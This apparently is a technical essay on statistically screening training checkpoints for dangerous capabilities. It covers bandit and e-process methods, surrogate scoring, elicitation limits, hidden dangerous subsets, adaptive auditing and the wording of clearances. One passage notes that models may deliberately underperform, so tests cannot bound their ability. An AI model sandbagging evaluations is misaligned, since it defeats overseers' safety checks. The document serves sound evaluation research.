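All these plans use uniform sampling within a round and drop cleared checkpoints between rounds. This is the sensible default when the developer expects no crossing and results come back slowly, because a more elaborate rule helps mainly when there is a crossing to find and results return fast enough to redirect the search. Even when the task is to classify every arm as above or below the threshold, uniform sampling achieves the best possible worst-case rate if the arms are unrelated, as Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier (2020) prove in *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*. They measure a mistake by how far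 the misclassified arm is from the threshold.

Theoretical results give less support for using a small fixed number of rounds. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the best arm in three batches on average with the fewest possible samples, but only as δ approaches zero. For ordinary values of δ, the number of batches it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) proves a similar result that also covers thresholding. Its method starts with a guess at the problem's difficulty and doubles the guess in each phase. The expected number of batches is at most five plus the base-2 logarithm of the true difficulty divided by the initial guess, or about 15 if the problem is 1,000 times harder than guessed.

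The three-round plan needs fewer batches because it is based on an assumed gap of about 0.1. If the strongest checkpoint were at 0.45, the plan would leave it undecided about 80% of the time. The developer would then need another round, but the risk of a missed crossing would not increase.

Runs that finish at different times cause a subtler problem. *Asynchronous Parallel Empirical Variance Guided Algorithms for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2017) lets a method choose its next run while earlier results are still outstanding. This is harmless for choosing runs, but a betting account must not use whichever scores arrive first. Suppose a checkpoint has a true rate of 0.5, its failures take one hour and its successes take eight. If the developer launches 20 runs and updates the account as results come in, all the failures arrive before any success. Eight failures are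 enough to clear the checkpoint, so the chance of a missed crossing is about 87%. To prevent this, the developer should enter scores in launch order, even if that means waiting for a slow run.

### If ability only rises during training

So far the checkpoints have been unrelated. If they instead come from a single training run in which ability never falls, clearing the last checkpoint clears them all. In case B, this takes about 200 test runs instead of 4,000. If the 20 checkpoints came from four branches of five, the developer would test the last one in each branch, using about 800 test runs.

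If the last checkpoint crosses the threshold, the developer may want to know which earlier ones are safe to return to. It can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the list whose status the result settles, and repeat with the other half. This method, called *bisection*, takes at most five tests of the other nineteen checkpoints to find where the crossing occurred. Noise makes this harder, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half.

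*Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems* (Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier, 2021) studies this case, the monotone thresholding bandit. The method has a fixed budget of T runs and must place every arm on the correct side of the threshold, given that the averages never decrease from one arm to the next. Without that assumption, the best possible error shrinks like exp(−T/H), where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all arms. With it, the error shrinks like exp(−TΔ²min), where Δmin is the smallest gap. Both rates omit constants.

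The second formula barely depends on the number of arms. In case B, H is 2,000 and 1/Δ²min is 100, so the assumption makes the problem about 20 times easier. In case A, H is about 219, so the problem becomes only about twice as easy. Cheshire and colleagues point out that, apart from constants, the monotone problem is no harder than classifying a single arm with the smallest gap.

The constants are large, however. For pass/fail scores, their proved error bound is

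exp( −TΔ²min/12 + 12 ln K ),

which falls to 5% in case B only after about 47,000 runs. A developer who wants a guarantee at a smaller budget can do an ordinary bisection with the sequential test, dividing δ among the steps.

All of this depends on the assumption that no earlier checkpoint is more dangerous than the last. Suppose the twelfth checkpoint is at 0.7 and the last is at 0.4, perhaps because later training for conversation weakened a technical skill. A developer who tests only the last checkpoint will almost certainly clear every checkpoint without testing the twelfth, and so miss the crossing, even though the test worked as designed. Extra runs on the last checkpoint would make this mistake more likely.

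*More compute, more capability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, provides evidence that progress is uneven. It found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The report compared released models, not checkpoints, and their overall averages still rose. But a danger test may cover a narrow skill, and worse results on a few tasks could then lower the average.

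Allowing ability to rise and then fall removes most of the saving. Cheshire and colleagues (2020) show that the budget for a given accuracy grows in proportion to K ln K for unrelated arms, ln K for rising averages and K for averages with a single peak. With 20 arms, these are about 60, 3 and 20. The peak may be a single checkpoint anywhere on the list, so the method has to test almost every checkpoint.

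A milder assumption can keep some of the benefit. If the developer can justify assuming that the last checkpoint is at most 0.05 weaker than any earlier one, then showing that the last one is below 0.45 puts every checkpoint below 0.5. If its true rate is 0.4, this takes about 590 runs with the best bet, compared with 149 for a threshold of 0.5, but still far fewer than testing all twenty in case B. The developer has to state the assumption as part of the resulting claim, because it cannot be verified from one checkpoint's scores.

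### Surrogate scores and active testing

A developer can also predict all of a checkpoint's scores, measure some of them, and correct the predictions by the average error on those. Poor predictions then require more runs, but they do not cause a dangerous checkpoint to be cleared.

*CELEUS* (2026) applies this idea to a fixed pool of N test items. Before testing, a cheap *surrogate*, such as a smaller language model, supplies a predicted score for every item. The method then selects items one at a time, favouring those on which it expects the prediction to be wrong, and obtains their real scores. After each item, it calculates

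Ŝ = (real scores so far + surrogate scores for the rest)/N + (y − s)/(Nq),

where y is the new item's real score, s is its surrogate score and q is the probability with which the method chose it. The first part, which excludes the new item's real score, fills the gaps with predictions. The second part corrects them with the inverse-probability weighting described earlier.

Suppose the surrogate predicts failure on all 50 items, but the model would pass 30. If the method picks the first item uniformly at random, the estimate Ŝ is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. Ŝ therefore averages 0.6, the model's true pass rate, even though the surrogate was wrong on 30 items. *CELEUS* feeds these estimates into an e-process to produce an interval that is valid whenever the developer stops testing.

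The guarantee requires that scores be bounded and that surrogate predictions be fixed before testing begins. The method must set each selection probability before the item's real score is known. Every remaining item must also keep a minimum chance of selection, because a wrong prediction about an item that could never be selected would go uncorrected. In the experiments, this minimum was 40% of the item's chance under uniform sampling.

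On three language benchmarks with pools of about 68,000 to 128,000 items, *CELEUS* needed 54–62% fewer real scores than a standard e-process with uniform sampling to produce a 95% interval 0.05 wide. A version with neither surrogates nor targeted selection needed 37–46% fewer, so much of the gain came from how the method samples and combines scores. The same work tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the items using scores already collected. In a simulation designed to expose the weakness of this regrouping, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

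*CELEUS* saves only on grading. The developer still has to run the tested model on the whole pool, because the method uses those outputs to decide which items to grade. This suits a test where answers are cheap to generate and expert judgement is expensive, but it would save nothing on the $400 that a PaperBench attempt costs.

Small pools are another limitation. To extend its result from the pool to the wider class of tasks, *CELEUS* widens the interval by an amount that depends on N. With the error split used in the experiments, this adds less than 0.01 on each side for 68,000 items but about 0.21 for 50. Even if the developer graded every task in a 50-task agent benchmark, the results could support a clearance at θ = 0.5 only if the pool average were below 0.29.

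*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) tries to make the runs themselves cheaper. Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results to predict a new model's chance of answering each question correctly, then choose which question to ask next. Their intervals stay valid even if the predictions are wrong, as long as every question has a positive chance of selection. But uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. When selection probabilities are very unequal, rarely selected questions get enormous weights, so the bets in the test must be small and evidence accumulates more slowly.

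Neighbouring checkpoints can supply the predictions. Suppose the results of checkpoint 19 match those of checkpoint 20 on 90% of tasks, with mismatches split equally in both directions. If the true rate is 0.4 and tasks are sampled uniformly, the variance of one observation falls from 0.24 to 0.10, so the developer needs roughly 60% fewer runs for the same precision. If only 76% matched, the predictions would not help, and below that they would make the estimate noisier. Unlike the monotone assumption, this method requires runs on every checkpoint, so a sudden jump in ability can show up in the scores.

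### Cheap tests that decide what to run

Other shortcuts use a low-compute score to decide which checkpoints get a full test. Hugging Face describes Flash-HELM, which tests many models coarsely and reserves detailed testing for the leaders. The research behind it found that the ranking stayed nearly the same with 100 to 200 times less compute. This works well for a leaderboard, where a mistake about a weak model matters little.

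In a safety screen, such a filter can cause a developer to miss a crossing. Suppose a short quiz selects five of 20 checkpoints for full testing, and the quiz has a 10% chance of leaving out a dangerous one. The risk of a missed crossing is at least 10%, however carefully the developer tests the five. In general, the risk can be as high as the filter's miss rate plus δ. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 independent examples of dangerous checkpoints, which is more than most developers will have. The filter would have to have selected all 59, and the new checkpoints would have to resemble them.

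The same quiz is harmless if the developer uses it only to choose the order of testing or the size of the first bets. A misleading quiz score might delay an alarm, but the developer would still need separate evidence for each checkpoint before clearing the list.

A shortened benchmark can also rank agents accurately but predict their full-benchmark scores poorly. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of the tasks. Across several ways of splitting the data, the best selection methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark. Their predictions of the full score were much less stable, and in one comparison the share of variation they explained fell from 90% to 54%. Because a danger threshold applies to the score, a developer who shortens the benchmark needs a new θ for the shorter version, or can use the shorter version only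 to set priorities.

Stopping runs early raises a similar difficulty, because dangerous successes may come late. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts an agent's outcome partway through a task and stops the run if the prediction is clear enough. On three agent benchmarks, it greatly reduced the number of steps with little change in success rates. But AISI found that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. On one longer simulated attack, no model finished with a budget below 30 million. Counting a stopped run as a failure could therefore clear a checkpoint that would have succeeded with more time.

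The developer could correct the average, in the same way as *CELEUS*, by letting a randomly chosen tenth of the runs marked for stopping continue to the end and giving each of their prediction errors ten times the weight. The large weights add noise, so the developer should compare the extra runs needed to offset it with the steps saved by stopping the other runs early.

### More checkpoints than the budget can cover

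Some lists of checkpoints are too long to screen affordably even with these savings. Pythia, a family of language models for studying training, has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all. Even if no checkpoint ever passed, clearing them all at θ = 0.5 would take 12,320 runs and cost about $900,000 at MLE-Bench prices.

*Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) presents a best-arm method for such lists. The method compares three arms at a time, gives the best one more runs, sets the middle one aside for a later comparison and discards the worst. Hwang and Park distinguish failures where the method misjudges the arms it has tested from failures where it never tests the best arm adequately. More runs on the leading arms reduce only the first kind of failure.

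A developer cannot clear the full list of checkpoints without an assumption about the untested ones, because an untested checkpoint could be above the threshold without changing any score the developer has seen. The developer can still clear a shorter list chosen before testing for reasons unrelated to the scores, but the checkpoints left off that list remain undecided.

Random selection supports a weaker claim about the full list. Suppose the developer picks 62 of the 2,464 checkpoints at random, tests each independently with at most a 5% chance of clearing a checkpoint that crosses the danger threshold, and clears all 62. If 5% or more of the full list crossed the threshold, the chance of clearing all 62 would be less than 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the checkpoints cross, but as many as 123 could still be dangerous.

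## What a clearance covers and how to check one

A clearance in case A supports only the claim that none of the 20 checkpoints averages 0.5 or more on these tasks with this setup. If one did, the screen would have had at most a 5% chance of returning "none". The developer usually wants to make the broader claim that none of the checkpoints can do the dangerous thing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind connects the two claims. The company defines the level of ability at which misuse could occur, then maps that level to a score on a set of tasks. If a model scores below that score, the company can make an *inability* argument that the model cannot cause the harm and so needs no safeguards against it.

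The error rate δ covers only errors about the score. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a dangerous checkpoint would score below θ on the test. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% takes more than twice as many runs and does not change that one-in-five chance.

### Weak elicitation

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If θ is 0.2 and the developer caps attempts at 2 million tokens, the best bet clears this checkpoint after about 32 runs. The clearance is correct for that cap, and further runs at that cap would only confirm the 5% rate. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If this checkpoint followed that pattern, it would cross the threshold at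 about 14 million tokens.

The effect is large for current models. In later tests, AISI estimated how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest models. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a cap that was high enough for last year's checkpoints may be too low for this year's.

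More tokens do not help on every test; on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. A developer can therefore raise the token cap on a few checkpoints until scores level off, then fix the cap before the screen begins. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10, so the 430 runs of case A would cost around $4,300.

Tokens are only one part of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI ability, argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. The amount of elicitation needed depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether their testers' efforts match those of likely attackers. It gave one framework 75% on this criterion and called for specifics,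 such as how much computing power the company would use for fine-tuning.

A model may also underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests do not establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, so more runs do not correct for deliberate underperformance.

### A tested version that is not the strongest

An attacker may be able to make a stronger version of the model than any on the developer's list. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk by not testing versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. The post says that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that its public reports did not make clear that it was doing them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability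 Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' testing, lists tests of helpful-only models but does not mention task-specific fine-tuning.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or training the refusals away, while testing the public version shows how well the safeguards work. A screen for dangerous ability therefore needs to include versions without safeguards.

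A smaller mismatch can arise when a developer tests a checkpoint from shortly before the released one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final" checkpoint. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, although outside testers of the refusal policy had an early snapshot. In bandit terms, a near-final checkpoint and the released one are different arms. A clearance for the near-final checkpoint covers the released one only if the developer assumes that the last stretch of training changed little. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether a company ran its final safety tests on the version it released.

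### Tasks that miss the threat

AI has helped novices much more in computer-based biology tests than in laboratory trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a laboratory trial in which 4 of 77 participants with AI completed the core steps for producing a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet.

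A screen based on written protocols could therefore flag a model that gives little help in the laboratory. But the laboratory result does not clear the models, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of success. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the models date from mid-2025.

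CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm than that actor's existing tools do. A novice and a well-equipped laboratory lack different things, so one set of tasks with one θ is unlikely to suit both.

### A threshold on a poor stand-in

Even if the tasks are relevant, the developer may score the wrong thing. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, examines three common measures. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. A refusal rate can understate the risk, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions when it answers. Severity scores for harmful answers cover only the requests that the model answered.

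Where θ is set can matter as much as which measure is used. Bowen and colleagues used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, scored 70–75%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Two of the four models would cross a θ of 60%, but none would cross 80%. The choice between those thresholds depends on what a model with a given score could help someone do, which repeated runs of the same questions cannot show.

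Anthropic faced this problem in September 2026 with a test of how well a model can run online influence campaigns. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a helpful-only version of the model scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the test and its targets were simulated people. A bandit method would have raised an alarm, because it compares the score to the threshold without assessing the test itself.

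### An average that hides a dangerous subset

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds 90% of the time on five of 50 tasks and 30% of the time on the other 45. Its average success rate is 0.36, so with θ = 0.5 the best bet clears it after about 75 runs. If those five tasks cover the step that attackers find hardest, the test has cleared a dangerous checkpoint because its average is low.

Averages also don't show how far the best attempts got, which may matter more to an attacker who can try repeatedly. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that the strongest model completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, while the best single run in the study completed 22.

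A developer that knows which subsets matter can give each one its own threshold and one account per checkpoint. With five subsets and 20 checkpoints, there are 100 accounts, and the developer answers "no checkpoint crosses on any subset" when all of them reach 20. Adding subsets, like adding checkpoints, takes more runs but does not raise the target. The answer covers only the subsets the developer thought of.

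*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses unlisted subsets. One of its examples is a language-model tool that extracts information about patients' social needs from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and was below 83% in 11 of them.

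### Testing the system and the auditor

Zhou and colleagues consider an auditor who chooses each test case after seeing the earlier results. In their setting, a high score means the system works well. A *failure mode* is a subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a limit q. In a danger test, the equivalent would be a class of tasks on which a checkpoint succeeds too often.

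The framework tests two null hypotheses at once:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode. More precisely, from some point within a budget of m observations, every subgroup that the auditor picks will be a failure mode. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the system has passed this audit.

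Each hypothesis has its own e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier. The auditor rejects a hypothesis when the evidence against it reaches 20, which limits the error rate to 5%. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor does not need to correct for running two tests.

They can both be false, however, if a failure mode exists and the auditor's strategy never finds it. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as m grows without limit, exactly one of them is true if the strategy is *consistent*. A strategy is consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the average score of the subgroups the auditor picks eventually settles below q. Even without consistency, in this limit they cannot both be true, because an auditor who has settled on subgroups below q has found a failure mode. Consistency ensures that they cannot both be false, because the auditor eventually finds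 a failure mode if one exists. If the strategy is not consistent, passing the audit does not show that the system is sound.

A second theorem shows that before the m-th observation, no valid test has more than a 5% chance of passing even a sound system. This is because an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have the same results until then as one who never will. The framework therefore starts collecting evidence for a pass only at observation m. With the first experiment's settings of q = 0.85 and m = 40, even a system that answered everything correctly could not pass before observation 58.

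In that experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system with a weakness in chemistry. Its chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the most severe version and 60–77% in the mildest, compared with at least 85% in biology and physics. They repeated each audit 100 times, with up to 250 observations each time. The adaptive auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after each answer to predict where the system would fail next. It found the weakness much more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. An auditor with information about the weakness from the start needed only 15–25 observations.

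The auditors with fixed plans often passed a system that had a failure mode. Those passes were statistically valid because the auditors' strategies did not find the failure. When the system had no weakness, every auditor usually passed it, but the better ones needed substantially more observations. A quick pass may therefore indicate a weak auditor.

The second experiment used the clinical notes, with q = 0.83, up to 400 observations and 40 repetitions. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it sampled more often from those where the tool was less accurate. The correlation between sampling frequency and accuracy was −0.84. A test of the overall average would probably not have flagged the tool, since its 88% average is above the limit.

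A clearance for a list of checkpoints does not depend on the auditor's skill in this way, because the Box rule requires evidence against every checkpoint under any sampling rule. But nobody can list every prompt, tool or kind of task, so the search for the strongest elicitation is an audit in Zhou and colleagues' sense. If the search finds nothing, how informative that result is depends on how capable the searcher is. Before the search begins, a developer should decide how much effort to put into it, and afterwards should report who did it and with what resources.

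Zhou and colleagues point out that when the auditor writes the test cases, a pass applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor tends to write, which may differ from those that occur in use.

### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer who receives a clearance can check the statistical claim first, in this order.

1. *Did the developer fix θ beforehand?* The record should show a date for θ that is earlier than the first score. A developer who sets θ afterwards can place it just above the highest upper bound. The bounds would still be valid, but θ would no longer mark a danger.

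2. *Which checkpoints did the developer leave out, and why?* The reviewer should compare the list with a full inventory of saved versions, including branches, helpful-only versions and the one intended for release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developing and using a model internally can already endanger the public, so "we will not release it" is a weak reason for an omission. A low score is not a valid reason either.

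3. *How many runs did each checkpoint get?* The smallest number is more informative than the total. It cannot be below the minimum number of clean runs given earlier, which is 299 for θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The reviewer should also ask how many different tasks the runs covered and what happened to runs that crashed.

4. *Were the bounds valid for adaptive stopping?* If the developer used constant bets, the reviewer can check this from the numbers of passes and failures alone. For 79 passes in 199 runs, the four betting accounts described earlier add up to 23.4, which is above the required 20. They give an upper bound of 0.498. The exact binomial bound for the same scores is about 0.46, but it is valid only if the developer chose 199 runs in advance. A report that combines binomial bounds with different numbers of runs for each checkpoint has probably used the wrong formula.

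5. *Did the test setup change?* The reviewer needs the version of every prompt, tool, grader and token cap, with dates, because scores from before an improvement can hide a crossing. Corrections to scores matter too. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* records that a better check found 11 unintended solutions on a web-search test. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, and eight were still correct. That is reasonable for a performance claim, where the worry is an inflated score. In a danger test, rechecking only the successes can only lower the score, so the reviewer should ask whether the developer also looked for failures caused by broken tools or grading errors.

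6. *What was the bound for the checkpoint nearest θ?* The list is only as clear as this checkpoint, so an average across checkpoints is no substitute. A sequential test that stops as soon as it can will leave the bound just below θ, as in the example of 0.498. A developer who wants a visible margin has to keep running that checkpoint, or set a lower θ at the start.

If the developer kept every score with its date and setup, the reviewer can often correct for a threshold set late, an invalid bound or a change in the test setup without new runs. To do this, the reviewer recalculates the bounds using a justified θ and only the runs from the final setup. An omitted checkpoint needs its own runs.

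If the statistical claim holds up, the reviewer still has to judge whether the test measures the danger. That judgment requires expertise in the threat, and a smaller δ doesn't help with it.

### Wording the result

Developers already publish all three kinds of answer, mostly without numbers. In its September system card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. The summary gives no bound on the chance of a missed crossing, so this judgment is a best guess in the sense used here. OpenAI published what amounts to an "undecided" on Astra in August and an alarm in September.

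With the test from the running example, a clearance in case A could read as follows.

> None of the 20 listed checkpoints averages 0.5 or more on task set 3 with setup 2. If any did, the chance that we would report this result would be at most 5%, no matter when we stopped testing. The list includes every saved checkpoint. We fixed the threshold, tasks and setup before the first run. We did 427 runs in total, with at least 8 per checkpoint. Checkpoint 14 came nearest the threshold, with 79 passes in 199 runs and an upper bound of 0.498.

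The line names the tasks and the setup, and it does not include the words "safe" or "incapable". Any argument that a score below 0.5 means the checkpoints cannot do the dangerous thing belongs in a separate statement, with its own evidence.

An alarm in case C needs a lower bound instead, and it should not imply anything about the rest of the list.

> Checkpoint 7 averages at least 0.5 on task set 3 with setup 2. It passed 63 of 90 runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.502 on its average. The chance of wrongly reporting that any of the 20 checkpoints averages at least 0.5 is at most 5%. The other 19 are undecided.

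In case B, a developer who can afford only 1,000 runs will probably end with neither answer.

> The screening is undecided after 50 runs on each of 20 checkpoints. We can neither clear the list nor identify a crossing checkpoint. The highest upper bound is 0.711, for checkpoint 3, which passed 26 of its 50 runs. Until further runs settle the question, we will apply the protections required for a crossing checkpoint.

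The last sentence keeps readers from treating "undecided" as "none". In a similar part of its August announcement, OpenAI said it had paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

If the developer later gets money for more runs and hasn't changed the setup, it can continue from the existing accounts. The first 1,000 runs still count, and the error rate stays at 5%.
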